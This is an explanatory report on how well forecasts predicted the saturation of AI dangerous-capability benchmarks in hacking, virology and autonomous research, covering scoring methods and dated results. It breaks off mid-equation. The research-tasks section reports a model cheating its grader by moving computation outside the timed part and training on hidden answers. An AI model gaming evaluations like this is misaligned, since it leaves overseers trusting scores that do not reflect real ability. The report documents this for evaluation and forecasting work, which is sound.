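# How well forecasts predicted the saturation of dangerous-capability benchmarks

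## What was forecast, and how a forecast of saturation is scored

Dangerous-capability benchmarks are graded tests of whether an AI model has abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, solving the practical problems of growing a virus, or carrying out AI research without supervision. The models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Testers often run them as agents, which means the model issues a command, receives the result and then tries something else. Developers use the scores to decide what safeguards a new model needs, and governments use them to judge how much time they have to prepare.

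Several groups have tried to estimate how much time remains by forecasting when models would reach particular scores. Models have since reached many of those scores, so we can now compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison depends on what counts as passing a test and how we measure a forecast's error, and neither is obvious.

### Early warning, and what a tier is

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework names high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and biological threats, and requires evaluations before a model is released. OpenAI says it will delay the release or add safeguards if the risk looks unacceptable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading models by the time of its *Frontier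 AI Trends Report*. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracks how fast AI is improving at hacking to help governments prepare, and works with bodies that advise businesses.

A single very hard test would give little warning, because models would fail it completely until shortly before the danger arrived. Testers therefore include easier tasks too, and group tasks of similar difficulty into tiers. AISI defines its four hacking tiers by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides a set of 70 tasks into 18 for a technical non-expert, 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. These boundaries are loose, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates apprentice level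 with less than one year.

Models master the tiers at different times. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, The Decoder reported, while every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks by February. A forecast about "AISI's hacking tests" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a tier.

### The tests

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 hacking tasks. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. They graded each task by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They intended the benchmark to stay relevant for years.

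AISI's own full suite has 96 hacking tasks, and the 70-task subset keeps old and new models comparable. Each task tests a single skill, such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out an attack of many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that ranges without active defences would soon fail to separate the strongest models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest range as of December 2026, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

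The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and other experts reviewed them. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. Of the remaining questions, 221 include an image.

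RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. The starting code scores 0 and a strong human reference solution scores 1. A model that beats the reference scores above 1, and the scale has no fixed maximum.

METR, a research non-profit, maintains a suite of 228 software and research tasks that draws partly on RE-Bench. METR converts a model's success rates on these tasks into a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR relies on estimated rather than measured times.

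### Saturation, baseline crossing and declared risk levels

Saturation is the point at which models score so near the maximum that a test no longer tells stronger models from weaker ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the idea a statistical form. They require that the top models' scores be statistically alike and that those scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. To check for likeness they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

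R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

Here n_eff is the square root of the number of questions, which stops very large benchmarks from looking artificially precise. If R is below 1.96, the gap is within the noise. The saturation index, exp(−R²), runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the leader scores 95% on a 40-task test and the fifth model scores 90%. The standard error is about 15 points, so R is 0.34 and the index is 0.89, which is in the "high" band. Under the 1.96 rule, even large gaps on small tests can count as noise. On 40 tasks, scores of 95% and 70% would also be treated as a tie, although the index would drop to 0.22.

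Because a benchmark's true ceiling is hard to know, Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead. A cluster of models at 30% can therefore produce a high saturation index. They call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model may end it. When models cluster at 30%, a test of dangerous abilities can still detect large gains because most of its tasks remain unsolved, but at 98% it can detect almost no further improvement.

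A model crosses a baseline when it matches a stated human score, which can happen long before saturation. The VCT is the clearest case. Virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave each of them questions matched to their declared specialities. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them on those matched questions, but it scored only 43.8% on the whole test.

The expert baseline is low because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, and an individual expert often misses that consensus. People with doctorates or equivalent experience also scored low on AISI's own open-ended questions, with 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The highest achievable score is uncertain too, because SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. If the key is wrong on those questions, a perfect virologist would score below 100%, and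 the test could saturate before models reach 100%.

People also confuse saturation with a developer's declaration that a model has reached a risk level. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the "critical" cybersecurity level for its coming Astra model, and it tightened security before making a final determination. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as critical, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI defines the level by what a model can do to well-protected systems with little or no human guidance, and its evidence included previously unknown flaws. Because a declaration is a judgement on mixed evidence, and "cannot rule out" is a deliberately cautious standard, anyone forecasting a declaration has to predict the company's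 caution as well as the model's ability.

### Elicitation

All of these events also depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, extra attempts and computing budget. In two weeks, AISI raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving only the software around it.

The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting one task, can matter even more. AISI holds it at 2.5 million tokens when estimating time horizons, so that results stay comparable over the years. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The same model can saturate a suite under one budget but not another, so a forecast that does not specify the budget has no single right answer.

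### What forecasters predicted

There are three kinds of forecast. The first extrapolates from benchmark scores, either directly or through an observational scaling law, which is a statistical fit on existing models that predicts scores from a shared measure of general ability. The second extends the trend in the best models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, using the time it takes to double (the doubling time). The third uses surveys and tournaments to collect predictions from specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments).

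A published trend line is not always a forecast. AISI warns that its own curve is "not a future prediction". If someone extends that curve to predict a date and the date is wrong, the error is theirs rather than AISI's.

A forecast can give the benchmark score expected on a given date, the date when models will reach a given score, or the probability of an event. Each type needs its own scoring method.

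A forecast may give the score expected on a particular date, such as 60% on Cybench at the end of next year. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, in percentage points. If models reach 80%, the error is −20, and the negative sign means the forecast was too low. The sign must be reported, because without it two forecasters who miss by 20 points in opposite directions would look alike. The plain average of their signed errors, however, would be zero.

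The error in a forecast date is naturally measured in months early or late. If the date has passed and no model has reached the score, only the minimum error is known so far. The outcome itself can be dated by when the model was released or when its score was published. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT, but SecureBio reported this more than a year later. The release date is the right one for judging whether a method tracked progress in AI, but the publication date also matters for judging whether anyone got a usable warning.

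Probabilities are harder to fault, because a forecaster who gave a 20% chance to something that then happened may have been unlucky. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 20% forecast scores 0.64, and would have scored 0.04 if the event had not happened. Brier scores are informative only when averaged over many questions. An error in months can't be calculated from a single probability, but if the forecaster gave probabilities for several dates, the date at which they pass 50% can serve as the central estimate.

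Many forecasters also give ranges, and interval coverage is how often outcomes fall inside them. Of ten 80% ranges, about eight should contain the outcome; if only four do, the forecasters were overconfident. Coverage alone favors wide ranges, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the outcome, so the width of the ranges should be reported too. The questions are also seldom independent, because one unusually strong model can push several outcomes out of range in the same week.

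A forecast can be scored only against a result on the same test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a later version of the VCT with 279 questions and reports results only for the 107 that need no image, on which experts score 21.1%. When METR revised its task suite and testing software, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so a forecast that was right on the old measure would have seemed to underestimate progress on the new one.

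### The same miss in points and in months

In an invented example, the best model scores 50% on a hacking test. A forecaster predicts that the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks will triple every year, which gives scores of 75% after one year, 90% after two and 96.4% after three. A week later, a company releases a model that scores about 75%, a full year ahead of the forecast. Progress then continues at exactly the pace the forecaster expected, so the forecast stays a year behind.

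| Time since the forecast | Forecast score | Actual score | Miss in points | Miss in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 75% | 25 | 12 |
| One year | 75% | 90% | 15 | 12 |
| Two years | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 12 |
| Three years | 96.4% | 98.8% | 2.4 | 12 |

The size of the forecast's error depends on when it is checked. The error is a large 25 points after a week but only 2.4 points after three years, which is less than one task is worth on a benchmark of Cybench's size, so someone who checks then might call the forecast excellent. In both cases, a defender who used the curve to decide when protections had to be ready was a year late.

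Measuring forecast errors in months has its own weakness near the top of the scale. On a 40-task version of this test, going from 20 solved tasks to 21 moves a model about one month along the curve, but going from 38 to 39 moves it about eight months. A single lucky run near the top can therefore look like most of a year's progress. Errors in months are most reliable for scores in the middle of the scale.

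Time horizons have no 100% mark, but forecasts of them are still hard to score when a suite has too few long tasks. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR measured for models since 2023, that interval spans about nine months of progress, so two forecasts that far apart could both fit the result.

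## When the cyber, biology and autonomy tests were passed

Models overtook the human baselines on the VCT and RE-Bench in 2024 and 2025. Between November 2025 and May 2026 they also used up most of the range that Cybench, AISI's hacking suite and METR's task suite could measure. Some of these dates are less certain than they look, because developers ran many of the tests on their own models and sometimes changed the set of tasks from one model to the next.

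### Cybench

At the end of 2024, the best model solved about 35% of Cybench. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved 32 of the 39 tasks (82%). Within a few months, the best score was 100%.

The 100% scores appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7. Anthropic withheld this model from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it only to organizations that maintain important software. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the card's cybersecurity pages, lists the values in Anthropic's Cybench chart as 0.89 for Opus 4.5, 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.00 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A publicly available model therefore first reached the top of the scale in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, although Anthropic published this version of the score two months later.

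Opus 4.5 therefore has two Cybench scores, 82% and 89%. The lower score covers 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. For the higher one, Anthropic ran only 35 tasks because of limits in its testing infrastructure, and it corrected grading errors that had marked successful answers as wrong. The smaller subset could explain the whole difference. If the 35 tasks all come from the earlier 39 and Opus 4.5 had failed the four that were dropped, its 32 successes would give a score of 91% on the remaining 35. If it had solved all four, it would have 28 successes and a score of 80%. The grading corrections could also explain the difference, and Anthropic didn't report how much each change contributed.

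The number of attempts also causes confusion. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each task and the other models thirty, and reported the average success rate per attempt. Extra attempts make that average more precise but don't raise it. Testers can also use a much more generous rule and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 96% chance of solving it within thirty attempts.

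For a forecast of the score at the end of 2025, 82% is the fairer outcome to use, because anyone who checked at the time would have found that number. A forecast of 89% would be seven points too high compared with 82%, but exactly right if the other score were used.

Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its runs, and Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models. Other tests in the same card support this. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model has to reproduce a known weakness in real open-source software from a general description. According to hugobowne, Opus 4.5 scored 0.51, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied on Cybench despite this 16-point gap.

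Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were much further apart on a test that Anthropic built from flaws in the Firefox web browser. Models had to turn known crashes into working attacks on a version of the browser's code engine without its usual outer defenses. Opus 4.6 scored 15.2% and Mythos Preview 84.0%. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic removed those and ran the test again. Mythos Preview then scored 85.2%, but the share of its attempts that achieved full control fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The other successful attempts achieved only partial control. Anyone forecasting success on this test would need to specify whether partial control counts.

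### AISI's longest tasks and its two ranges

AISI's evidence is valuable because AISI is not a developer. Six of its single-skill hacking tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest would take 12. In spring 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

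AISI has timed few human experts on these six tasks, so it is uncertain how long the tasks take experts. But the two models' near-perfect scores do not depend on the timings. The suite had no harder tasks on which the models could fail, and AISI placed both models at the limit of what it could measure.

The cyber ranges were further from saturation. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for 6 successes and about 7% to 65% for 3, so the results do not establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at "The Last Ones".

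These results show that both models could complete the attack under favorable conditions. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and thought a larger budget would probably have improved the results further.

These results came from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had tested first. Anthropic had reported weaker results from external partners, who tested an early snapshot. The snapshot completed a corporate attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on a range simulating industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code. The research group Epoch AI attributed some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the difference between versions.

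The date a test was passed also depends on which version of the model is counted. Anthropic's staff were using the first early version on February 24, six weeks before the company published the model's system card. February is arguably the right date for scoring forecasts about what AI can do, and April or later for forecasts about published results.

By December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had also solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

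### The hacking tests that came next

Testers needed harder benchmarks almost immediately. Epoch AI noted that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to saturation, which hid a large difference in the models' ability to develop exploits. The difference appeared in Epoch's Cyber-ECI, a single score that combines many hacking benchmarks, after two new tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were released.

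ExploitBench saturated quickly, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 100% in September 2026. In November the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, called it "essentially saturated" after reading Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%. Some of the tasks have no solution, so the maximum possible score is below 100%, and 39% could be closer to saturation than it appears. CyScenarioBench also still had room for improvement.

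Anthropic changed its own choice of benchmarks just as quickly. In April it recommended CyberGym as a better guide than Cybench, but the cybersecurity results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, include neither. A forecaster who switched to CyberGym in April would have had five months before Anthropic's main reports stopped providing results to check forecasts against.

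Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and reported results on CVE Rediscovery, a set of 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The difference is only 8.3 points, but Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 vulnerabilities, compared with about 342 for Opus 5.5. Because the vulnerabilities were already public, a model might have seen some of them in training.

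Finding new bugs avoids that problem and has no maximum score. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. But each round of scanning leaves Firefox with fewer and subtler bugs, so the task changes with each measurement. Such results are therefore a poor basis for scoring forecasts, even though they are closer to the real concern.

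Developers have drawn different conclusions from similar scores. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as critical for cybersecurity in September. According to thezvi, Anthropic still said in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second tier, which requires fully autonomous operations with new offensive techniques and the ability to adapt and persist.

### The VCT and other written biology tests

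Models had exceeded the VCT's human baseline more than a year before SecureBio published the test in April 2025. The top score at publication was 43.8%, achieved by o3.

Anthropic published most of the later scores, for its own models. Opus 4.6 reached 48.3%, and Mythos Preview reached 57.4% in April 2026. In September, Anthropic reported 59% for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. The best score rose by less than five points between o3 and Opus 4.6, then by nine points in about two months, and hardly at all after that.

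Differences in testing may explain part of this pattern. Anthropic's April figures are the highest that any tested version of the model achieved, including versions without safeguards, whereas its September chart shows averages over all trials. Anthropic also updated its testing software before September. Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56% on the old software, and the update reversed their order. Anthropic did not regard the differences as meaningful, and gaps of three or four points between recent models should carry little weight in judging a forecast.

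The VCT now looks like the stagnation that Akhtar and colleagues described, with models bunched together well below 100%. The five most recent Anthropic scores run from 48.3% to 59%. For those two scores and the VCT's 322 questions, their formula gives an R of about 0.65, far below the 1.96 needed to count the gap as real. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the remaining questions are simply hard or models are reaching the limits of an answer key on which experts often disagree.

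Other written tests were saturated earlier. In its April card, Anthropic dropped all the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated in November 2025. It kept two long virology tasks, each with a threshold of 0.80 for notable ability. Opus 4.6 missed the threshold on one with 0.79, and Mythos Preview passed both with 0.81 and 0.94. Mythos 5.1 later scored 0.81 and 0.87. The difference of 0.02 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on one task is too small to date the pass precisely.

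Models have not passed one of the older automated tests, which concerns DNA order screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for 1 of 10 targets, and even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all 10. The low score gives little reassurance, because Anthropic doubts that the automatic grades reflect what would work in reality and plans to retire the test for that reason.

### Which biological risk levels models reached

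AI companies first declared higher biological risk from their models in 2025. Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in July. Both described the step as a precaution rather than a finding that the model had definitely reached the risk threshold.

Anthropic reorganized its policy in February 2026 and now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means a model can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, while acknowledging that it is hard to be sure. It has not declared that any model has reached CB-2.

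The CB-2 threshold became stricter during the year. In April the test was whether a model could significantly help a team with expert backing. Anthropic admitted that many models already passed this test if it was read literally, because they made such teams more productive, and said that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. By September a model had to be able to replace the rare specialists whose expertise is the main barrier. An April forecast that a model would reach CB-2 by December could therefore be correct under the old wording but not the new one.

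The evidence behind these decisions comes mostly from people rather than automated tests. In April, more than a dozen experts tried Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic would have taken ratings of 4 from at least a third of them as a sign of CB-2. None of the experts gave a 4, and the median rating was 2.

Anthropic also asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol for a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors that would make it fail. Biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5. Anthropic's threshold for notable performance was fewer than 1.8 errors. The groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, so Opus 4.6 may not be worse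 than Opus 4.5 at this task. Mythos Preview did better at analyzing and designing biological sequences, where its average score beat three quarters of 57 human specialists but not the best of them.

By September experts still gave a median biology rating of 2, and those who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5. But one exercise suggested that the gap was narrowing. Five biologists with PhD-level training, some of them plant specialists and the others generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. The plant specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This evidence is weak because there were only five teams, but it bears directly on whether a model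 can substitute for scarce expertise.

In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. In the company's latest exercise, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages quoted by thezvi, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed it. Without a stated pass mark, forecasters can't tell from the scores how close a model is to a threshold.

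### RE-Bench and the research tasks

On RE-Bench, the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, so models appear to have passed the human baseline of 1 in 2025. But the 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. A model with that score would average 0.81 overall if it scored 0 on the other two. To reach 1 overall, it would need to average about 0.68 on those two, which is plausible, but the published score isn't enough to confirm it.

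Models saturated Anthropic's own research tasks soon afterwards. The company had designed them as "rule-out" tests, so it could be fairly confident that a model that failed lacked the skills to speed up AI research dramatically, but a pass did not prove that a model had those skills. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, had passed the marks for top human performance, and that the suite no longer provided evidence of safety.

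The results varied by task. In one task, the model has to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. Mythos Preview also exceeded the 40-hour mark on a forecasting task, but on a compiler task it passed 77.2% of the complex tests, short of the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. All three models scored above 0.6 on a separate internal suite, with Opus 4.5 at 0.604 and Mythos Preview at 0.65.

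Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. On one task it moved the computation outside the part the grader timed, and on another it trained on the hidden answers. Anthropic excluded the affected runs and had people check the best results, so the scores above should be genuine. Without these steps, an automatic grader could have recorded a much earlier or larger success.

### METR's task suite

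METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 to prevent this, but the long tasks it added were sufficient for only a few months.

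METR added Opus 4.6 to its published results on February 20 and corrected an error in its calculations on March 3. Two days later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated and did not take the exact figure literally.

On May 8, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it formally warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. After that, a forecast of, say, a 30-hour horizon could not be scored properly until METR had longer tasks.

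METR published a new set of measurements on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a program could check the answer. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

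OpenAI's internal data show a similar gap between performance on tidy tests and on ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Yet Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of around 12 hours on METR's suite in February. The models and tasks were different, and METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. The comparison still shows how far wrong forecasters can go if they treat a horizon on one suite as a general measure of autonomy.

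Success depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Even some of the replacement tests are nearly saturated. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and, in remarks that thezvi quotes, relayed Anthropic's report that the model solved a clear majority of tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic research. The model also nearly saturated a long task of which earlier models had solved half to three quarters.

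### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the April version of its policy, a model reaches this threshold if it can replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. That month, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In an internal survey, only 1 of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In September, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold either.

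In November, Anthropic maintained in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold. The day after the release, the company said in a securities filing that it had made "a determination that we have met this threshold". Both statements can be true because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects, and Anthropic based the filing on what it expected from future models. thezvi argued that current models had met the threshold too, citing an estimate that progress was running at 1.88 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The interval includes 2, so the estimate neither establishes nor rules out a doubling.

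### The dated record

The table gives the month the developer released the model or, where the release is not the relevant event, the month the tester published the result. "Spring 2026" covers AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Event | Model | Date | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 82% on 39 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Cybench | 100% on 35 tasks, corrected grading | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026; published April | Anthropic |
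| Cybench | 100% on 35 tasks; developer calls the test uninformative | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic |
| AISI's six longest hacking tasks | 100% on all six | Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | AISI |
| AISI's six longest hacking tasks | 100% on five; sixth solved without token limit | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | AISI |
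| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | Solved | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | AISI |
| ExploitBench | 100% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | 341 of 869 tasks; not saturated | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| CVE Rediscovery | 89.6% | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
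| VCT | Above the median virologist | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024; published April 2025 | SecureBio |
| VCT | 43.8%, against experts' 22.1% | o3 | April 2025 | SecureBio |
| VCT | 57.4% | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic |
| VCT | 58% | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 on both | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic |
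| Higher biological risk level | Declared as a precaution | Claude Opus 4; ChatGPT Agent | May 2025; July 2025 | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) | Not reached | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 on five of seven tasks | Best published score | End of 2025 | — |
| Anthropic's AI research tasks | No longer useful for ruling out risk | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic |
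| METR's task suite | 50% horizon of about 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | METR |
| METR's task suite | Estimates above 16 hours declared unreliable | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | METR |
| AI research threshold | Declared met, on expected progress | Future models | November 2026 | Anthropic |

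## Forecasts from benchmark scores and scaling laws

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted the best AI agents' January 2026 scores on Cybench, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. The Cybench forecast was about six months too slow, the RE-Bench forecast was even slower, and the SWE-bench forecast was slightly too fast. The team published its data, equations and errors on past scores, so we can also look for the step that went wrong.

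### From computing power to general ability

Earlier forecasts of this kind started from training compute, the amount of calculation a developer spends on training a model. Within a family of models trained the same way at different sizes, the error E falls predictably as compute C grows:

log(E) ≈ β log(C) + α

Lukas Finnveden in 2020 and David Owen in 2024 applied the idea of scaling laws to predicting benchmark scores. Because a score can't exceed 100%, Owen used an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. He could predict average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks, which is a problem for anyone forecasting a single hacking test.

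The same amount of compute may also produce far more ability in one developer's model family than in another's. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a measure of ability calculated from the models' own test scores. They called their laws "observational" because they used existing models instead of training new ones.

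Ruan and colleagues began with the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that best capture how the models differ. The first component, PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. It was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so they interpreted it as general ability. Two further components, for reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

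Within each model family, PC-1 rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, but a model's family mattered little once its ability was known.

The last step links ability to the score y on a target test:

y = σ(β·S + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

S contains the model's three components, and β gives the weight of each. The function σ produces the S-shaped curve. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, are easier to work with because they rise linearly with ability. One unit of log-odds takes a model from solving 50% of tasks to 73%, and the next unit takes it to 88%.

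Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included tasks on which other researchers had reported sudden, unpredictable jumps in ability. With enough models in the sample, the jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the weaker models' scores often indicated where the rise would come. The team published its curves in May 2024 and found that September that they predicted the scores of 20 newer models well.

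The method also worked on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks. The team left out GPT-4 and Claude 2 and accurately predicted their scores from much weaker models. Programming ability had a large weight in the prediction. The result is encouraging for forecasting scores on hacking tests, although two models are a small sample.

None of these predictions included a date. An observational scaling law predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so someone must first build the model and test it. To forecast scores for January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues also had to predict how capable the best models would be by then.

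### Six methods and their errors on past scores

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods. Each started from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while the others first predicted a measure of general ability and used that to predict the score. The measure was either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people choose the better of two models' answers.

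The method they chose for the final forecasts has two equations:

z = c·t + d

y = σ(e·z + f)

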